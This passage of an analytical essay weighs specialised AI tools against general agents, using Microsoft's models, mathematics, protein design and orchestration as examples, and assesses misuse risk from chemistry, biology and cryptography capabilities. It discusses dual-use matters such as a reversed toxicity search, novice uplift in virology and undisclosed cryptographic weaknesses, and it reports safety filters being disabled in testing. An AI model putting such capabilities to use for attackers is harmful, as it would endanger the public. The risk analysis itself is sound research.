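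Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of the company's aims. The engineers wanted the underlying model to be "capable across a wide range of domains", and they trained it on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, books, academic papers, news and code. They then used trial and reward to turn it into three specialists, one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for coding agents and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety.

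Microsoft built three specialist models and then merged them. The engineers collected worked answers from each one, filtered out the bad ones, and trained a single model to reproduce the rest. A light round of further training then improved its safety and style. During that round, performance on complex reasoning slowly declined unless the engineers kept some science and coding problems in the mix and allowed long answers. This looks like a mild case of negative transfer, the effect that Goldfeder and colleagues cite against general models. But the remedy took little effort, and specialisation here was a stage in making a general model.

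Suleyman's own descriptions changed in the same direction. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) wrote that the company was "building a superintelligence lab". In an interview reported in eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he called the June models "the basic building blocks of a superintelligence", a foundation for systems that can see, hear, communicate and reason. He also wanted Microsoft to be able to train models "at the absolute frontier" without depending on OpenAI.

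In October the company announced a larger general model, MAI-Base-2, in a post titled "Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI". A base model comes from the first and most expensive stage of training, before developers adapt it to particular uses. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, compared with roughly one trillion in MAI-Thinking-1. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Microsoft made the comparison privately, using information about OpenAI's models that outsiders don't have, so the exact margin deserves some caution, but Microsoft has clearly invested heavily in a general model.

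A week later, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* described the company's medical programme. The programme centres on the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, which asks for information about a patient, requests tests and revises its diagnosis. It outscored individual physicians on simulated cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports plans for a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

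Suleyman's 2025 essay presented this orchestrator as an example of narrower, domain-specific superintelligence. Yet according to *Microsoft's New AI Tool May Be Four Times Better at Detecting Disease*, the version he was describing queried general models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Only the procedure for directing those models was specialised for medicine, and anyone with access to the same models could write a procedure for another field. The product is domain-specific, but containing the general models it uses is a problem for the companies that make them.

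A partnership with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, may come closer to what the essay promised. Olsen (2026) reported in *Mayo’s latest AI bet* that the partners are developing a health model that should support earlier diagnosis and treatment planning. Microsoft calls it a "frontier model", a term that usually refers to the most capable general systems. In *Microsoft 2.5*, Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, told Foley (2026) about building the company's own frontier models and tuning them for specific industries. A medical model made that way would be specialized only in its final training and would probably keep much of its general ability.

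### Why a "mixture of experts" is one model

Both of Microsoft's large models are "mixtures of experts", a common design whose name misleadingly suggests a group of specialists. If the name were accurate, most of the general models on the market would be collections of narrow ones, and the factual premise would be much better supported.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. An ordinary layer uses all of its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large block of parameters with many smaller blocks, called experts, and adds a small network, called the router, that scores the experts for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. According to Microsoft AI's report, MAI-Thinking-1 has 78 layers, and every second one is a mixture-of-experts layer that uses 8 of its 512 experts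 for each token. As a result, only about 35 billion of the model's trillion parameters (under 4%) are active for each token.

A mixture-of-experts design lets a model store a great deal in a trillion parameters while using roughly as much computation per token as a far smaller model. Engineers train the router and all the experts together, with a penalty for sending too many tokens to a few experts, and do not assign subjects such as medicine or law to particular experts. Some experts may come to respond mostly to one language, or to computer code. But an expert is only a piece of one layer and cannot answer a question by itself. Consecutive words can pass through different experts, and every word also passes through the parameters that all tokens share.

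A second kind of router, in the software around the models, reads a whole request and sends it to one of several models that could each work alone. A company can withdraw one of those models, restrict who may use it, or test it separately. For safety purposes, a mixture of experts counts as a single general-purpose model, because a company has no comparable way to remove its knowledge of chemistry and leave the rest unchanged.

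### General models in specialists' fields

In mathematics, developers have moved from specialised to general models within about two years. In July 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The company reported in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) that they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

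A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and it scored 35 points, enough for gold. An experimental OpenAI model, which the company described as general-purpose, got the same score. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explained in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad* that the team had trained this version of Gemini further on theorem-proving data and had given it good solutions to other problems and some general hints. It was therefore somewhat specialised, though much less so than AlphaProof.

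By 2026 general models were producing new mathematics. Anthropic's Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample was very quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. In December, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work under a mathematician's guidance, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Computers checked the main theorems. Specialised software, which found the proof itself in 2024, now checks proofs that general models find.

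Mathematics suits general models unusually well, because people write it as text and a proof is either valid or not. Protein design is a harder test for them. To design a protein that binds to a given target, such as one on the surface of a virus, designers have usually used several specialised models in turn. One generates a three-dimensional shape that should fit the target. Another generates chains of amino acids, the protein's building blocks, that should fold into that shape. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold then helps designers reject the chains that are unlikely to fold as intended.

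In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 showed evidence of binding across five targets. However, specialised models helped to supply the amino-acid sequences and to choose which candidates to test. The experiment shows that a general model can take over the planning and much of the design, but not how well it would do without specialised help.

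About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026), a summary of a report in *Nature*. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa et al., 2025) had reported success rates from 10% to 100%, depending on the target, for a method that relies on AlphaFold. The rates are not directly comparable, because the two sets of targets differ and some proteins are much harder to bind than others, but they suggest that specialised methods remain at least competitive. A laboratory wanting the best result today would probably use both methods.

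Specialised models are still clearly ahead in weather forecasting, where the input is a grid of temperatures, pressures and winds, and the output is another grid. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2024) reports that the specialised model GenCast was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 97% of 1,320 measures. GenCast produces a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on a single chip. There is no obvious reason to train a language model to match this when it can run GenCast as a tool and explain the result. Similar reasoning applies to predicting protein structures, and to many jobs where the data are measurements and the same calculation is repeated millions of times.

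### Small models and routers

The best commercial argument for specialisation is lower cost. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Nvidia, argues that agents use language models mainly for a few repetitive jobs, such as extracting a date or writing a call to another program, and that these jobs don't need a model that can discuss a wide range of subjects. The paper defines a small model as one that can run on ordinary consumer hardware quickly enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. It estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

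They also looked at three open-source agents and estimated that small models could reliably handle between 40% and 70% of the calls to large ones. They were advocates of the idea and had not rebuilt the agents to test these estimates. They recommended that developers record what an agent asks its model to do, group the requests into recurring tasks, train a small model for each task, and keep a large model wherever the agent needs general conversation or reasoning. The result would be a composed system that still includes a general model.

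A small, cheap AI model can still be general. *The case for artificial manifold intelligence*, a forum post in favour of small specialised models, points out that a query to a 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly 70 times the computation of a query to a 1-billion-parameter one. It also describes Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that outperforms the much larger GPT-4 on some scientific reasoning tasks. But Phi-4 is a language model that can attempt many kinds of task. Its success shows that general ability is getting cheaper, which is hardly evidence that the market is turning away from general models.

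Microsoft has the most developed business case for models that are actually specialized. In July 2026, Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* argued that "frontier generalist models aren't necessary for every task" and that a model tuned for one product could match or exceed their performance at much lower cost. Microsoft had already sold this kind of tuning as a service. In the June speech, Microsoft AI described a model tuned for the spreadsheet program Excel that was comparable to GPT-5.4 and up to ten times more efficient, though according to a footnote, Microsoft projected the cost figure from published prices. The June coding model is a stronger example. It has 5 billion parameters, according to Microsoft, and scored 51% on a demanding software-engineering test, compared with 53% for MAI-Thinking-1, which has 35 billion active parameters.

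Seven more models followed in November 2026, most of them specialised. The following comparisons come from Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*.

| Specialised model | General model in the comparison | Quality relative to the general model | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Higher, on one cybersecurity test | Under 2% per task |
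| MAI Code 2 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 98%, on coding | About 40% of the price |
| MAI Code 2 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 96%, on coding | 5% of the price |

The price differences are large, even after allowing generously for the seller's choice of tests and rivals. Smith (2026), in *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models*, interprets the release as a bet that software teams need affordable models for particular tasks more than they need the best available model for every job.

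Whether a buyer should take the cheaper model depends on what a mistake costs. If the model saves 95 cents per task but fails on four more tasks in every hundred, it saves $95 per hundred tasks and is worth using only if each extra failure costs less than about $24 to fix. A wrongly sorted email costs less than that, but a faulty change to a bank's payment system costs far more. Specialized models will therefore do best where tasks are frequent and errors are cheap to catch, and general models will still be used for difficult, unusual and expensive work.

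Routers let buyers have both. Microsoft already uses one in its programming editor VS Code, where users who choose the automatic setting may get the small coding model without selecting it. The arithmetic is attractive. If the large model costs $1 a task, the small one costs 5 cents, and a router sends 80 of every hundred tasks to the small one, the bill falls from $100 to $24. Of that $24, however, $20 still goes to the large model. Counted by requests, such a system is mostly specialised, and counted by spending, it is mostly general. (A router also makes mistakes, and each hard task that it sends to the weak model adds to the cost.)

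Microsoft's first cybersecurity model beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points on a test of finding software flaws, at half the cost, according to Suleyman. But Kobsik (2026), in *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier*, points out that the result required an orchestrator that sent the hard tasks to OpenAI's reasoning models. The specialist model made the system cheap, but it is much less clear that it could have beaten Mythos on its own.

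Demand has grown for both efficient models and the most advanced ones. In April 2026 the news site Semafor described a market for models that perform slightly worse than their competitors but run more efficiently. A month later it reported that demand for the most advanced models was growing far faster than demand for open-source ones, which it did not consider real alternatives for the most useful work. Both reports can be true because customers can economise on routine work and pay for the best model elsewhere. Neither report separates narrow models from small general ones, so they provide only limited evidence about specialisation.

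Specialised models can be agents rather than tool AI. Microsoft's coding models are agents that edit files and run programs, and Microsoft AI advertises the November family at a price "that lets you run agents 24-7". Low prices make it practical to leave an agent running continuously, so in this case specialisation encourages autonomy. At the same event, Microsoft announced isolated environments for running agents and central controls for the companies that use them. Suleyman's essay had presented a narrow field and restricted autonomy as parts of one approach, but Microsoft's customers can buy specialised models without much restriction on their autonomy.

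### Which design dominates

Of the four designs, the largest developers mostly use a general-purpose model that calls tools. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic use this design for their most ambitious work, and Microsoft has spent heavily to have its own such model. Composed systems, in which an orchestrator or router assigns work to cheaper models, are quickly becoming more common. In most of the examples here, a general model still does the planning or handles the hardest cases, so the two designs increasingly overlap. In parts of science, such as weather forecasting, people still commonly run a specialised model by hand. Whether any existing system counts as a single AGI depends on the definition, but several companies are openly trying to build one.

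There is firm evidence about what these companies train, because general base models are expensive and hard to hide, but weaker evidence about what customers use. Developers publish prices and test scores much more readily than the number of requests each kind of model handles, and routers could shift most requests to specialist models without outsiders noticing. The balance between general and specialist models may also change as specialists improve. It would be a sign of a real move to specialised tools if large developers stopped training new general base models, or sold systems for difficult work that contained no general model. Neither has happened at Microsoft, which has the strongest incentive to specialise.

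The premise that specialised tools can give buyers what they want is therefore partly true, and most convincing for frequent, well-defined tasks. In 2026, developers are building both specialised tools and general agents, so the premise that they will build the tools instead of the agents is false for now. They commonly make the specialised tools by tuning a general model or building a procedure around one.

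## Harm from a model that is strong in one field

Skill in a field becomes dangerous when the field includes ways of doing great harm and a shortage of that skill holds attackers back. A chess engine plays far better than any person but isn't dangerous, because its moves have no effect beyond the board. A translation model does affect the world, but a lack of translation rarely stops someone who is planning a massacre. A model that supplies the missing skill doesn't need goals of its own, because a person supplies the goal, along with the money, the materials and the willingness to act.

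Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that loss of control depends on AGI but argues that misuse does not: "Narrow expertise in a dangerous domain is enough to cause disaster." Its main example is an expert who wants to make a new biological weapon and has a model with strong biological capabilities. Someone with years of training and a working laboratory may lack only the design, which a model that designs molecules could supply, but someone without that training and laboratory would still lack nearly everything else needed to make the weapon.

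### A drug-discovery model in reverse

The best-known demonstration comes from chemistry. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, used a generative model to propose new molecules and scored each one to guide the search. Molecules normally lost points for predicted toxicity. For a Swiss conference on scientific threats to security, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues reversed this penalty so that predicted toxicity earned points.

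They published the result in 2022. In less than six hours, the system had proposed about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules (Suuberg, 2022, *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*, citing their article). Some were known chemical-warfare agents, and others were new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic. Urbina found it unsettling how easy this was. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," he said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

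This system was tool AI in the strictest sense, since it only returned a list. Its narrowness did not make it safe, because knowledge of what makes a molecule poisonous is equally useful for avoiding poisons and finding them.

But nobody made any of the molecules or tested them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, therefore draws lessons only about how easily the team redirected the search and how many candidates it produced. The list included known warfare agents, which suggests that the scores tracked real toxicity to some extent. This is much weaker evidence about the new structures, because a search for the highest predicted toxicity will also pick out molecules whose toxicity the software overestimates.

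The experiment also did not address how anyone would produce a substance in quantity or deliver it. Known chemical weapons are already lethal, so a shortage of poisonous molecules is probably not what stops most would-be attackers, and the skill the experiment demonstrated may not be one they lacked.

### Biological design tools and language models

A better design could matter more in biology, because some biological agents spread from person to person. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished two ways AI might add to the danger. Language models could make existing knowledge available to more people. Biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data to help design proteins or other biological agents, could enable skilled groups to make something more harmful than anything in nature. Sandbrink described most of these risks as speculative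 at the time.

Bengio and colleagues report that researchers used a model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first time generative AI had designed something on the scale of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people. AI-generated designs often fail to work as intended, so a laboratory still has to test them to find the ones that work.

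Biological AI tools are easy to obtain. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, which is about one in seven of all the highest-performing tools. The rating took accessibility into account, so some overlap between high misuse potential and open source is expected. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools.

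Teran (2026) reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review of developments up to the spring, that the tools have since improved steadily but without a sudden jump. Governments could still prepare for larger advances. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Lee (2026) proposes an "if-then" framework that matches each hazardous capability with a policy response if a tool reaches a given threshold. This approach is attractive because people who disagree about how close the tools are to a threshold can still agree on what to do if one crosses it.

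General-purpose models raise a different worry, because they can explain and advise as well as design. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at diagnosing problems with virology procedures. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards as a precaution. They had no definite evidence that the models could help novices develop weapons, but they could not rule it out.

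The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, as reported in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

Later results are less uniform. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported that AISI had found models giving stronger answers to biology questions, but still struggling to complete a DNA design task from beginning to end. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's newest flagship model before its release and found it highly capable in biology, but SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes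 mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct leap.

Someone with good answers and a feasible plan from a model is still some way from having a weapon. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is mainly about the gap between test scores and real danger. Bengio and colleagues point out that most evaluations examine one tool at a time, whereas an attacker might use several AI systems in a longer process, so the evaluations may understate or overstate the risk. Law and secrecy make better evidence hard to get. Testing weapons development directly could break national laws or international treaties, so researchers usually study harmless procedures that require similar skills.

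### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography comes closer to the simplest route, because the dangerous product is knowledge. Much of the encryption that protects messages and payments relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Someone who finds a fast enough method can read private data or forge a digital signature without a laboratory, though they still need computing power and access to the data.

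General-purpose models have started to find such methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from July 2026, describes two attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use.

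The next discovery was more serious. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The companies informed the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also brought forward their own move to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

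Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or disclosed whether the flaws only weaken them or break them completely. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem extended to anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of encryption. This advice is a precaution and does not establish that either is broken.

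A discovery of this kind could be harmful even if it takes years to become practical. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A foreign intelligence service that does this has the data, computers, staff and motive. If it lacks only the mathematics needed to decrypt the data, a model could supply that. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect attacks to improve, although officials see no immediate threat.

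Anthropic and OpenAI build general-purpose models, so this case shows how one capability could cause harm but does not show that a specialised model has reached the same level. A system that could only do mathematics would be just as dangerous if it found the same flaws, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one that good. General models have overtaken specialised provers in much of mathematics, which suggests that broad training may be a good way to produce an exceptional narrow skill, even when an attacker would need only that skill.

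### Which obstacles remain

How much one skill helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker can do. Suppose an attack has five steps and failure at any of them ends it. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the five chances multiplied together. An expert with a 90% chance at each of four steps but a 10% chance at the fifth, design, has an overall chance of about 7%. A design tool that raises the 10% to 90% lifts the overall chance to about 59%.

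A novice with a 10% chance at every step would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. The same design tool would raise that only to about once in 11,000, while a general assistant that doubled the novice's chance at each step would raise it to about once in 3,100. These numbers are invented, and real steps are seldom independent, but the example shows how one tool can greatly raise an expert's chance of success. A novice's chance can remain very low even after a large relative improvement, although there are far more novices than experts.

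History suggests that design is often not what stops people from making biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make them under a lead scientist with a doctorate in virology. According to Sandbrink, he may have confused a bacterium with the toxin it produces, and he failed at a laboratory procedure even with written instructions to follow. A design tool would have solved neither problem, but an assistant that could answer questions and diagnose failed experiments might have helped with both.

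Much of what laboratory workers know is tacit, or unwritten. Sandbrink distinguishes between kinds of tacit knowledge by how far an AI assistant could replace them. An assistant cannot give a beginner skill with a pipette, but it could pass on small adjustments that experienced workers make without recording them, and combine knowledge from fields that usually require several specialists. Organisation is another barrier, and it has little to do with biology. The Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes had trouble coordinating large teams in secret, and AI that let a few people do the work of many would remove that obstacle.

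| What an attacker needs | Help from a specialised design tool | Help from a general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A design or method | Potentially large | Growing, partly because it can operate design tools |
| Knowledge of how to carry it out | Little | Considerable where words are enough |
| Practised manual skill | None | Little, unless robots do the work |
| Controlled materials and equipment | None | Little |
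| A team that can work in secret | Little | Potentially large, if it replaces some of the people |

The row on materials explains why many biosecurity specialists want companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Sandbrink considers mandatory screening particularly effective because every digital design must eventually be made into something physical. But a design tool could produce a harmful sequence unlike any known one, and screening that compares orders with known dangerous sequences may miss it. Screening therefore has to improve as the tools do.

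Experiments can test how far a general assistant helps with the practical rows. The Los Alamos pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. A much larger trial tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave them eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus not known to cause disease. Half the participants had only the internet, while the others also had the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off.

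Few people in either group finished the core sequence, with 4 of 77 succeeding with the models and 5 of 76 without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of about 0.75 to 2.6 times. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

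Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later examined the trial participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding the novices back. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Better models can remove bad advice, though they can do little about a lack of practice. The trial therefore probably understates how much current models can help a novice, and only a repeat of it could show by how much.

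General assistants also make specialised tools easier to use. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can now operate biological tools and that developers are adding chat interfaces to design software. According to Teran, coding agents similarly lower the barriers to computational biology. There is little research on how much this adds to the overall risk, or whether it mainly helps novices or people with some expertise.

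### Whether danger needs generality

The strongest case for danger from a specialised model involves users who need the least help, such as a government that already has laboratories, trained staff and ways of keeping a programme secret. According to Sandbrink, the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might harm friendly troops. Iraq never used its own biological weapons, probably because it doubted that they would work and feared retaliation. A tool that made such weapons more predictable would weaken some of these objections, and a government's trained staff would not need it to explain basic laboratory work.

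If misuse counts among the gravest dangers of AI, those dangers don't all require a general system. It is uncertain whether today's design tools are good enough to cause a catastrophe, but a person can misuse a tool that is neither general nor autonomous. Human control of every action doesn't protect others when the person in control wants to cause harm.

Generality matters more for who can carry out an attack. A novice needs help with many different steps, which a broad assistant can give and a specialised model cannot. But this assistant need not be an AGI. It can be much worse than people at most kinds of work, act only when instructed and leave the physical tasks to its user. A shift from general assistants to specialised tools would therefore probably reduce the danger from novices more than from experts and governments.

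A specialized model could be harder to safeguard than a general one. A company that runs a general model on its own computers can filter requests and correct faults. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters disabled, rarely refused one class of dangerous request, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Most biological design tools have no comparable safeguards, and once a developer has released a tool for anyone to download, nobody can reliably add safeguards to the copies people already have.

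## How tools and coordination extend limited models

A model's performance on its own is a poor guide to what it can do inside a larger system. A language model that often gets long multiplication wrong can write a line of code that calculates the answer correctly. A model that loses track of a long project can still finish one small piece of it while other software keeps track of the rest. If enough limited models can also make up for one another's weaknesses, they could together pose many of the dangers people fear from AGI, even if no AGI exists.

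### From a tool call to a team

Suppose a user asks a language model how much a company's profit margin changed last year. The software around the model has already added a list of tools to the model's input, with each tool's name, description and accepted parameters. The model calls a search tool to get the company's filings, then writes a short program to calculate the margins. The program fails because one of the figures contains a comma. The model reads the error message, corrects the program and runs it again. It then writes an answer instead of calling another tool, which ends the loop of calls and results.

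The model doesn't change during this loop, but its input grows with every round, and each model can take in only a limited amount. Lin, writing for the programming-software company Cursor in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, suspects that this is why single agents drift on long jobs. An agent working alone has to keep both the overall goal and the details of the current step in its input, and it tends to lose one or the other.

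Agents with limited abilities can complete a larger task when an orchestrator divides it among them. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends in those figures. Agent A then combines everything into a summary, completing a financial analysis that none of the agents could have produced alone.

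Agent A's job as orchestrator is harder than it looks in the example. It has to know what a financial report should contain, notice if Agent C's figures are from the wrong year, and judge whether the trend from Agent D makes sense. Much of the team's general ability is in Agent A.

Someone also has to connect Agent A to the others. If 20 applications each need a custom connection to 50 tools, that makes 1,000 connections, but if all of them follow one standard, each application and tool needs only one adapter, or 70 in all. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is one such standard. It lets an application request a list of a server's tools and call them in an agreed format. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, is a similar standard for connecting agents. Each agent publishes a short description of its skills and where to reach it, and another agent can then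 send it a task and receive the result without any information about its internal workings. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may increase general ability as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

Publishing a description of an agent's skill doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures between agents that work for different people and keep some information private. These failures include capabilities that other agents never discover and discovery that depends on wording. The best-known earlier classification, which covers teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace, has no equivalent of either failure. An open network of agents may therefore use a much smaller share of its combined skill than a company's own team.

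### The arithmetic of long tasks

Longer chains of work can also fail at more points. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one bad step ruins the result, a 20-step task succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. LeCun uses the same formula to argue against language models, but applies it to pieces of text instead of steps of a task.

Adding a checker raises the success rate considerably. Suppose it examines each step, catches 90% of the errors and allows one retry. A step succeeds at the first attempt 95% of the time. In about another 4.3% of cases (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95), the first attempt fails, the checker catches the error and the retry works. Each step therefore succeeds about 99.3% of the time, and all 20 steps succeed about 86% of the time. The system finishes more than twice as many tasks as it did without the checker, using the same model.

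Most of the remaining failures are errors the checker missed, so a better checker helps more than extra retries. Unlimited retries would raise the success rate for 20 steps only to about 90%, whereas a checker that caught 99% of errors would raise it to 94% with a single retry.

| Checker, with one retry | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Catches 50% of errors | 97.4% | 59% |
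| Catches 90%, but also rejects 10% of correct steps | 98.8% | 79% |
| Catches 90% | 99.3% | 86% |
| Catches 99% | 99.7% | 94% |

These figures assume that errors at different steps are independent and that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. Except in the third row, they also assume that the checker never rejects correct work. The assumption about retries is the least likely to hold. If a model fails one step in 20 because it lacks some knowledge, it will fail the same step again, and the overall figure falls back towards 36%. A checker built on the same model may lack the same knowledge and approve the error. Early mistakes also tend to cause later ones. A wrong number in the second step can make every later calculation wrong, even though each looks correct by itself.

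Using different kinds of reviewers reduces shared blind spots. Cursor tried reviewing agents that saw the whole record of a job, only its output, or only the resulting code, and ran some of them on other models. Lin reports that no reviewer caught everything, but that reviewers with different weaknesses caught more together. He suspects this contributed a good deal to the quality of the work, though Cursor did not publish a test that isolates the effect.

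The best checker cannot make the model's mistakes. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, rejects every invalid step. With a perfect checker and two retries, the model would complete the 20-step task 99.7% of the time. Few subjects have anything like Lean, which limits how far results from mathematics apply elsewhere.

### What teams add to a single agent

Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator shows how much coordination can add, because the company's researchers also tested the underlying models without it. In 2025 they turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. The diagnostician starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions or orders tests at realistic prices, and commits to a diagnosis when ready. A separate model has the case file and reveals only what the diagnostician requests. In the orchestrator, one language model simulates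 a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one tracks costs, and one checks for consistency.

| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 practising physicians | 20% | about $3,000 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 79% | about $7,900 |
| o3 with the orchestrator | 80% | about $2,400 |
| o3 with the orchestrator, set for accuracy | 85.5% | about $7,200 |

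The comparison with physicians attracted the most attention but is the least informative, because the physicians were generalists who had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI on cases that a journal had chosen for their difficulty. The comparison with o3 alone is more useful. The orchestrator either matched o3's accuracy for less than a third of the cost or added about seven percentage points at a slightly lower cost. It added an average of 11 points across models from several developers. The orchestrator made a real difference, but most of the diagnostic skill was already in the model.

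Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams with single agents more systematically in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each alone and in four kinds of team. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* defines an independent team as one whose agents work in parallel without communicating and pool their results at the end. A centralised team has an orchestrator, members of a decentralised team talk directly to one another, and a hybrid team does both. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share the computing budget that a single agent had to itself. The tests used six sets of tasks and covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set.

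| Task | Single agent's success | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

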